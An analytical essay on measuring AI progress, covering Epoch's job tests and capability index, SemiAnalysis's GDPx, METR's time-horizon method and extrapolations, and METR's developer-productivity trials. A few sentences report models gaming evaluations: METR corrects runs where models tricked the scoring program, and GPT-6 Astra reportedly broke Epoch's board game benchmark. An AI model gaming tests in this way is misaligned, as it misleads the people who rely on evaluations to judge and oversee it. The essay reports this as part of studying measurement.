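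*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the employee standard. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by contrast, advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Both could be true if they describe different work, but it is up to OpenAI to say which industry and whose standards it means.

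Epoch's test is a small sample of eleven tasks from one research institute, and only some of them involve engineering. Epoch's staff also set the standard for work they do for a living. People's first drafts are often sent back for changes too, so it would help to know how an unaided new employee scores on the same rubric after one attempt.

Epoch has also tested agents on a whole piece of AI research. In InnovationEval, they had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. So far the test covers only one technique. Since Epoch chose one good enough to publish, most human researchers might not have matched it either.

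### Chip design and other high-value work

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx on 1 November 2026. The firm made its 206 tasks with 14 specialist partners. They cover 11 fields, including chip design, hardware design, software engineering, materials science and finance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 12%. Kan and colleagues report that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%.

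The scores are this low partly because SemiAnalysis wanted a test hard enough to separate future models, and most engineers would also score low on a set of very hard tasks. Safety filters lower the scores further, because some models refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. The main scoring also gives no credit for partly correct work in law and finance. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out the three filtered fields and allows partial credit in law and finance, and they concede that either ranking is defensible.

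The overall score is weak evidence for or against the claim that AI has passed chip designers, because it averages chip and hardware design with nine other fields, and models perform unevenly across them. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the ranking but is bad at software engineering, according to the article's subtitle. A fair test would give the chip tasks to working chip designers, with their usual software and a time limit, and compare their results with the models' on those tasks alone.

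SemiAnalysis also criticises GDPval from OpenAI and Agents' Last Exam from UC Berkeley for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a government list of occupations. It prefers fields where the strongest models will matter most. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but testing whether AI can do a typical engineer's job requires a sample of typical engineering, including the dull parts.

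### What a score leaves out

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A driving theory exam has some, because people who fail it are probably not ready to drive, but passing it does not show that someone can drive. Similarly, a model that scored 2% on SWE-bench Verified could not have replaced a programmer, but a score of 94% shows only that a model can write patches for small, well-described problems.

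Hong and colleagues give three reasons why AI models are less useful than their benchmark scores suggest. Benchmark makers try to distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare models with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, companies sometimes train their models for the test, and practice on thousands of similar problems raises the score even if the model has not memorised the answers.

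Contamination, the leaking of test answers into training data, is hard to rule out. Keeping the problems secret helps, but then outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Writing new problems prevents contamination only until someone publishes them. Epoch has started to audit other people's benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart list the verdicts on eight of them: one verified, three flawed, and four with too little information to judge. Stewart (2026) also reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch's own board game benchmark.

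Test conditions can also differ between models. MindStudio points out that OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra showed 99.9% on a reasoning test run by the ARC Prize team. Astra was tested with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, and the chart compared its result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. A real product may well include such software, so the score can describe Astra fairly while the comparison exaggerates its improvement over the older models.

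SWE-bench has no human baseline. The original human fixes pass every test, but only because the benchmark's makers chose tests that those fixes passed, and no group of engineers attempted the whole set under the models' conditions. GDPval does have a human baseline, because OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to compare an AI's work with a colleague's without telling them which was which. In September 2025 the best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons. The baseline covers only tasks in which the model received a full brief and the necessary files, whereas Epoch's models had to look for the files they needed.

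Results from a video game show how much an accurate headline can depend on the choice of baseline. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its games of Slay the Spire, a strategy game, at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting it wins 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

### A scale without equal steps

People who infer takeoff from benchmarks usually need to show that progress is speeding up, which requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Gregory Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better. Similarly, a model that moves from 40% to 60% on a benchmark has improved, but the scores don't show whether it has improved by more or less than a model that moves from 80% to 90%.

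Epoch tries to get round the limits of single benchmarks with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes as combining many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Its core is a formula for the score that a given model should get on a given benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits C, D and α to scores from about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. No model needs to have been run on every benchmark, because models run on several benchmarks link them together.

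Lewis objects that the choice of curve determines how big the steps are. With the logistic curve, going from 95% to 98% on a benchmark counts for as much as going from 50% to 72%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well and give different steps, and the scores can't show which is right. The numbers are also a convention, and Epoch, which once scored GPT-5 at 2.7, now scores it at 150.

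Perfect scores cause a related difficulty, since a score of 100% on this curve would require infinite capability. Anyone fitting the curve has to treat a perfect score as slightly lower, and how much lower affects the result. In the plain formula with α set to 1, treating it as 99.9% instead of 99% adds about 2.3 units to the difference between C and D. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticizes the current version of the index for this sensitivity.

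Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters less than the choice of benchmarks. The ECI has risen faster since late 2024, when AI companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At about the same time, researchers published many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where these models excel. If the index shifted towards these skills, progress would seem to speed up even if general ability rose at its old pace. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, which fits this explanation, but he calls the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch has found the same acceleration in a set of maths benchmarks alone, though most of those are recent too.

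### What an index can still show

Lewis accepts much of the usual reply that an index doesn't need equal steps to be useful. If one model beats another on most tests, it is probably more capable, and changing the curve is unlikely to reverse a large gap. He also finds that replacing each model's ECI score with its rank gives nearly the same result, with a correlation of about 0.97.

The index is also fairly stable. Epoch changed its statistical method in November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. The new method also gives probabilities, such as a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1.

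This reply holds for ranking models and for showing the direction of change. The ECI is good evidence that AI has not stopped improving, and because it combines many benchmarks, one contaminated test cannot easily distort the result. The reply does not support claims about acceleration, which depend on the size of the steps between scores. When Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and above the trend, Bogaart and colleagues sensibly called it just one data point.

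Small differences also deserve caution because scores listed under the same model name can change. Lee's early analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. By late October, Epoch had them at 169 and 166. Astra's three-point shift is more than half of Fable 5.2's winning margin.

### Why the top model can fail the job

A model can lead an index by doing better than other models and still fail a job test, which requires it to meet a standard that an employer has set.

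The two kinds of test also add up marks differently. A model's score on an index rises with every extra correct answer, while an employer usually needs all the important parts of a piece of work to be right. Suppose a report has ten requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would average 90% on a rubric, but only about 35% of its reports would meet all ten. Somebody would have to find the faults in the rest, which for a short task can take as long as doing the work.

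Another difference is that most benchmark problems are fully specified, whereas the models Epoch tested had to find out what they needed to know, use several tools and decide what a good result would look like. They did best at coding and data analysis and worst at work that required judgment. This is roughly what one would expect if companies train their models most heavily on tasks that a machine can check.

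A single ranking also hides differences between fields. Lee gives separate indices for maths and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. On Epoch's job tasks the two models roughly tied, even though the general index gives a 99% probability that Astra is more capable. The index may well be accurate for benchmarks in general, but an employer choosing between the two for a particular job would learn little from it.

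### Whether job tests are only a few months behind

Slow marking does not explain such failures. Enthusiasts often say that job tests lag because people need weeks to mark open-ended work, and newer models appear in the meantime. Anthropic did release Fable 5.2 only two weeks after Epoch's October report came out, but the November follow-up included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and both failed as well.

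Recent progress gives some support to the claim that models will meet the standard within a few months. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in nine months, and the top score on GDPx rose from 12% to 19% in under four weeks. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from its own test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

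Dropping tasks this way also makes progress look slower than it is. If models master two of ten tasks and the testers remove both, the average on the remaining eight may not change, even though AI can now do a fifth of the original work. Comparisons of Epoch's scores over time should therefore include the retired tasks.

Still, "a few months" is a forecast, and no job test has run long enough to support it. After his failed attempt in February, Ho expected AI to manage his tasks by the end of the decade. His tasks differed from those in October, so the rise from complete failure to 65% can't be extrapolated. The items that models still miss may also be the hardest to train for, because nobody has a quick way to check whether an experiment was worth running or a chart is clear. The lag could easily be short for well-defined work and much longer for the rest.

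Epoch could measure the delay between models mastering benchmarks in a field and doing job tasks in that field to the required standard. It would need to give each new model the same tasks, including retired ones, and have the same people mark the work without knowing which model or employee produced it. For each task, it would then compare the date a model first met the standard with the date models mastered the benchmarks.

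## Time horizons and what can be extrapolated from them

METR tries to avoid the scale problem of benchmark scores with its time horizon, which measures AI capability in human working time. A model's 50% horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that METR expects the model to complete with 50% probability.

METR's chart of these horizons, first published in March 2025, has probably done more than any other evidence to persuade people that AI is improving exponentially. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists citing it to show that AGI is close, people worried about safety citing it to show that catastrophe is, and chief executives changing strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart does not measure how close AGI or catastrophe is, or whether AI could replace a department.

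The horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, though people also misread it as how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours.

### How METR measures a horizon

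METR starts with a set of tasks. The January 2026 version has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take people from under a minute to about 30 hours. A typical task is to write a particular function or train a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories). Each task comes with a program that scores the result, and the instructions should contain everything a person or model needs to know.

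METR then pays professionals with an average of five years' relevant experience to do the tasks while being timed, usually about four people per task. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the pay as $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits quantities varying by multiples. For example, if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

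METR runs each model six times on every task. Its staff then look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is:

log( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, which gives t = 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

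*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's first estimates of GPT-5's time horizons when the model came out. They were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve, with β at about 0.57 and α at about 4.0. On that curve, GPT-5 should succeed on about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 27% of eight-hour ones, and its 99% horizon would be half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

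When a model has a 50% success rate across tasks of a given length, it often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either all the runs succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retrying a failed task is therefore less likely to work than the 50% figure suggests.

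The choice of curve is mostly a matter of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles, then tried a curve on which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves gave similar horizons and nearly the same ranking of models. The curves can differ more at high reliability. On the exponential curve, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 25.

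### From seven months to 3.6

The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. If the horizon grows from h₀ to h₁ in m months, the doubling time is m / log₂(h₁/h₀).

In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months across models released since 2019. An exponential trend fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity by a fixed date. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data rather than from the method.

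METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Estimates for the same models changed considerably. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. As estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

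By the summer this set was also too easy to measure the strongest models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

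| Version | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | Current rate | About 3.6 months |

The new figure in the last row is evidence that the faster growth has continued, not that growth has sped up again. It lies between two doubling times that the January version had already given, 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 2.9 months for the period since 2024. The difference between the first and last rows therefore doesn't show that progress has recently doubled in speed.

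That faster growth may also be confined to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

### Evaluations that METR's staff would not use

METR tried to test this in its November update by including tasks that call for judgment and resemble parts of AI research. In one, models had to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

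The first result is hard to interpret because METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Perhaps the best designs met a minimum standard but METR's staff still had no use for them, as happens with many human proposals. A fair comparison would need to show how many human proposals, written under the same conditions, the staff would have used.

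METR's researchers are good judges of such designs because they build evaluations professionally. But they are a small group at one organisation, and Faisal notes that the update has few judgment tasks. Going from clearly below the bar to borderline within a year is progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings. The 3.6-month figure therefore applies to work with checkable answers, and there is no comparable figure for judgment.

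Mythos 5 showed a similar contrast in METR's June evaluation. It solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it poorly judged which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research on frontier projects lasting several weeks.

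### How long until a month or a year of work

If a time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, it would reach H after d × log₂(H/h₀) months.

Sixteen hours, or two working days, is a sensible starting point for extrapolation because METR treats longer measurements on the January tasks as unreliable. From there, the time horizon must double 3.4 times to reach a work-month of 167 hours and 7.0 times to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours.

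| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |

These periods start when the best model had a 16-hour horizon. That was probably in spring 2026, since Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours in February. On the faster trend, models would reach the work-month in spring 2027 and the work-year in 2028. On the slower trend, those dates would be 2028 and 2030. If we start instead from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week, about 40 hours, the work-month is 2.1 doublings away. That would take 7 months from the model's release on the faster trend, or 14 on the slower one.

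Extrapolating the trend in time horizons assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but it has already changed once since 2019. If the faster growth came partly from companies spending much more on reinforcement learning, it may slow when they can no longer increase that spending so quickly.

The table also uses the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 2.5 doublings. If newer models have a similar gap, they would reach 80% success on month-long tasks nine months after the table's date for the faster trend and 17 months after its date for the slower one.

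*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how easily such a calculation can go wrong. In January, Cotra extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she chose 24 as her median forecast in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra, who had joined METR, was guessing the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The work-week horizon reported in November falls between her two forecasts, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks.

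Two models are too few to calculate a trend from. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and these two models alone would imply that time horizons double about every two months.

Cotra also doubts that the idea of a horizon still makes sense for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. But they can divide up a month-long project, and they should nearly always divide up one that takes several years. She suspects that many large software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

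Few 2,000-hour jobs would meet METR's definition of a task, which requires a single piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. There may therefore be hardly anything to measure at the work-year length in the table, and agents could be completing year-long projects well before the extrapolated date.

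AI agents have already done some very long projects, such as the Bun port, which Sumner guesses would have taken about 6,000 hours of human work. Cotra thinks agents already have horizons of over a hundred hours on extremely well-specified work. But she expects that dividing up projects "*probably* won't fully work" for everything, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months.

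### How uncertain the numbers are

The statistical uncertainty is very large for the strongest models. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is about the same as its estimate for Opus 4.5, which would mean no progress, and the gap between the ends equals 13 months of growth at one doubling every 3.6 months. The interval was wide because there were too few tasks that the model couldn't do. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

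The interval overstates the uncertainty about whether Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor. METR calculates its intervals as if it might have picked a different set of tasks, but both models attempted the same ones. If those tasks were unusually easy for AI, both estimates would be too high, but the comparison could still be sound.

The small number of tasks was a weakness from the start. *How to game the METR plot* objected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on tasks of two to four hours came from only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. An AI company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests. METR partly addressed this in January by enlarging its task set. With the larger set, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

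The human times are uncertain too, and the known biases don't all run in the same direction. Bonuses for speed shorten the recorded times, and so does counting only successes, because that leaves out people who struggled for a day and gave up. But METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, since the people it hires start out knowing nothing about the project. They also vary in skill, and those who do the software tasks have more experience than those who do the machine learning and cybersecurity ones. Long tasks often have no measured human time. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks in January, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates.

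METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

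Both results make sense, because if every recorded time were half what it should be, every horizon would also be half its true value, but the ratio between two models' horizons and the doubling time would not change. With an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. That error moves every date in the extrapolation by 1.2 doublings, which is about four months on the faster trend and eight on the slower one. The choice between the two doubling times matters much more for the date when the horizon reaches a work-year, because it changes that date by two years.

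ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and AI has progressed faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Overall, the evidence supports this well. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks based on which models solved them, then compared it with the logarithm of human time. A straight line accounted for 81% of the variation.

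Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, which they fitted to results from 26 models on all 228 tasks. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The curve also predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than a straight line did, by every measure they tried.

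This revises past estimates more than it weakens the trend, since the large changes are mainly for older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be an accurate record of growing ability with a slightly mislabelled axis.

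The finding is a bigger problem for extrapolation, because if the relationship between human time and difficulty has one flat stretch, it may have others beyond the longest tasks tested. If month-long tasks were barely harder than week-long ones, horizons would shoot up with little real improvement, whereas if they were much harder, progress would seem to stall while models were still improving. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight-line trend will continue.

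In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. When METR tried to apply the time-horizon method to understanding videos, that time hardly predicted whether AI would succeed. Another group got a similar result in 2026 on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

### Why a 16-hour horizon does not cover every two-day job

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, and the original paper showed that this matters. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that they often lack. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model from early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models are long out of date, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about current ones. The objection that the tasks are too tidy still applies, and METR largely accepts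 it.

METR replies that it has found similar exponential trends in several other fields. The horizons there can be much longer or shorter than in software, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The similar trends support the claim that AI is improving quickly in many fields, but the differences in horizon length mean that a 16-hour horizon in software can't be applied to bridge design or accounting.

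Even within software, how long a job takes depends on who does it. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Suppose an engineer at the payments company, who knows the billing program well, needs two days to change how it handles refunds. A newcomer might need a week, because they would first have to learn how the program works and which accountant to ask about it. On METR's scale this is a 40-hour task. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have about a 32% chance of success.

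That estimate still assumes that the written instructions contain everything the agent needs and that a program can recognise a correct result. The refund job may meet neither condition. If the accountants disagree about what a correct refund is, the engineer will spend part of the two days getting them to agree. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured on actual work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest.

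## Controlled experiments on how much AI speeds up engineers

Demonstrations, benchmarks and time horizons show what AI can do, but not how much faster engineers work with it. An agent that can do two days' work might save an engineer most of that time, or the engineer might spend a day checking its output. Measuring this speed-up, called uplift, requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without AI.

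A controlled experiment can measure how much AI speeds up engineers by randomly choosing the tickets on which each engineer may use it. The tickets done with and without AI will then be about equally hard on average, so any difference in time too large to be chance is due to AI. Comparing engineers who use AI with those who don't is a poor substitute. If the engineers at a payments company who use an agent close twice as many tickets as their colleagues, they may have been faster all along, or they may pick easier tickets.

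Early trials mostly found large gains. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review, reports that AI made people 56% faster at one small task, and that 4,867 developers in trials at three companies completed about 26% more tasks using it, with novices gaining most. The small task was writing a very basic web server, which resembles a lot of the code that models learn from. The number of completed tasks can rise just because people split their work into smaller pieces.

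### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tried to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their project for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each issue, so nobody could improve the result by splitting up tasks afterwards.

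Between February and June 2025 the developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. The issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The raw averages differed by more, 34%. By chance, the issues where AI was allowed were slightly harder, and METR used the developers' predictions to correct for this.

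Almost everyone had expected the opposite. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% cut and the machine learning experts a 38% cut.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it had no access to the unwritten conventions they had learned over the years. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and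 reviewing the AI's output.

An assistant has little to add in these conditions, and METR said at the time that AI might still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The sample was also small. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimated what repeats of the trial might find if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Repeats could plausibly find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking nearly three times as long. The analysis put the probability that AI slowed developers down in general at only 66 to 79%, even for early-2025 models.

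### Feeling faster

After the trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. It had actually slowed them down, and they misjudged this even though each of them had just spent many hours working with and without AI.

The developers' predictions of how long an issue would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time it did take, so they weren't bad at judging tasks. But someone who has just resolved an issue with AI knows only how long it took, and has to estimate how long it would have taken without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for less time.

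The developers in the trial reported their own task times. Recording the hours spent on a task is much easier than guessing the hours saved, so relying on these reports is less of a weakness than it sounds.

People have kept reporting large gains since then. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast, while the median estimates of how much more valuable it had made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. Still, METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew how the trial had turned out.

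Gains in speed and value can differ even if everyone reports accurately, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose an engineer uses an agent to make a refund chart in one hour, when making it by hand would have taken a 40-hour week. The engineer did the task 40 times faster, but if the chart was not worth a week of work, the company gained less than a week of work.

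The trial shows that self-reported productivity gains can be badly wrong, but not that they are always too high. This is a reason to seek other evidence alongside the gains that staff at AI companies report.

### How the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The last column below converts each change in time into an uplift, where 1 means no effect.

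| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

METR did not say its new data showed an 18% productivity boost, although Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, noticed people posting that it had. Both new confidence intervals include zero effect, and METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown.

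The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% told METR that they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to participate.

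Leaving tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI saves nearly half the time. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no time saved.

METR concludes that its estimates of the speedup from AI are probably too low. Its argument assumes that developers are roughly right about which tasks AI helps with most, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. Another problem could make the estimates too low even if developers are wrong about this. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that were taking longest, the measured average time without AI is too short, which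 makes the speedup look smaller than it is.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and struggled to say how long either task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That conclusion is reasonable given the intervals, the likely direction of the bias and what developers said in interviews, but the intervals alone don't establish it, and the size of the speed-up remains unknown.

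Such results also go out of date quickly. The best estimate for the returning developers went from a slowdown in one trial to a speed-up in the next within about a year, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than any they used. The 19% slowdown, which people still cite as a fact about AI coding tools, is a result for developers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Control groups when nobody will work without AI

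METR has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, since people may accept a day without AI more readily than a month. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether a coin toss allowed AI, but even more of them would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

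Engineers who do agree to work without AI may no longer be a good comparison. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who depend on AI are now much slower without it than engineers were before they had it, and imagines a task that took eight hours in 2024 taking 20 today. If so, comparing against these engineers would overstate how much AI has sped up engineering since 2022, whereas METR's second trial probably understated uplift. They would still be the right comparison for predicting what would happen if a company lost access to AI tomorrow.

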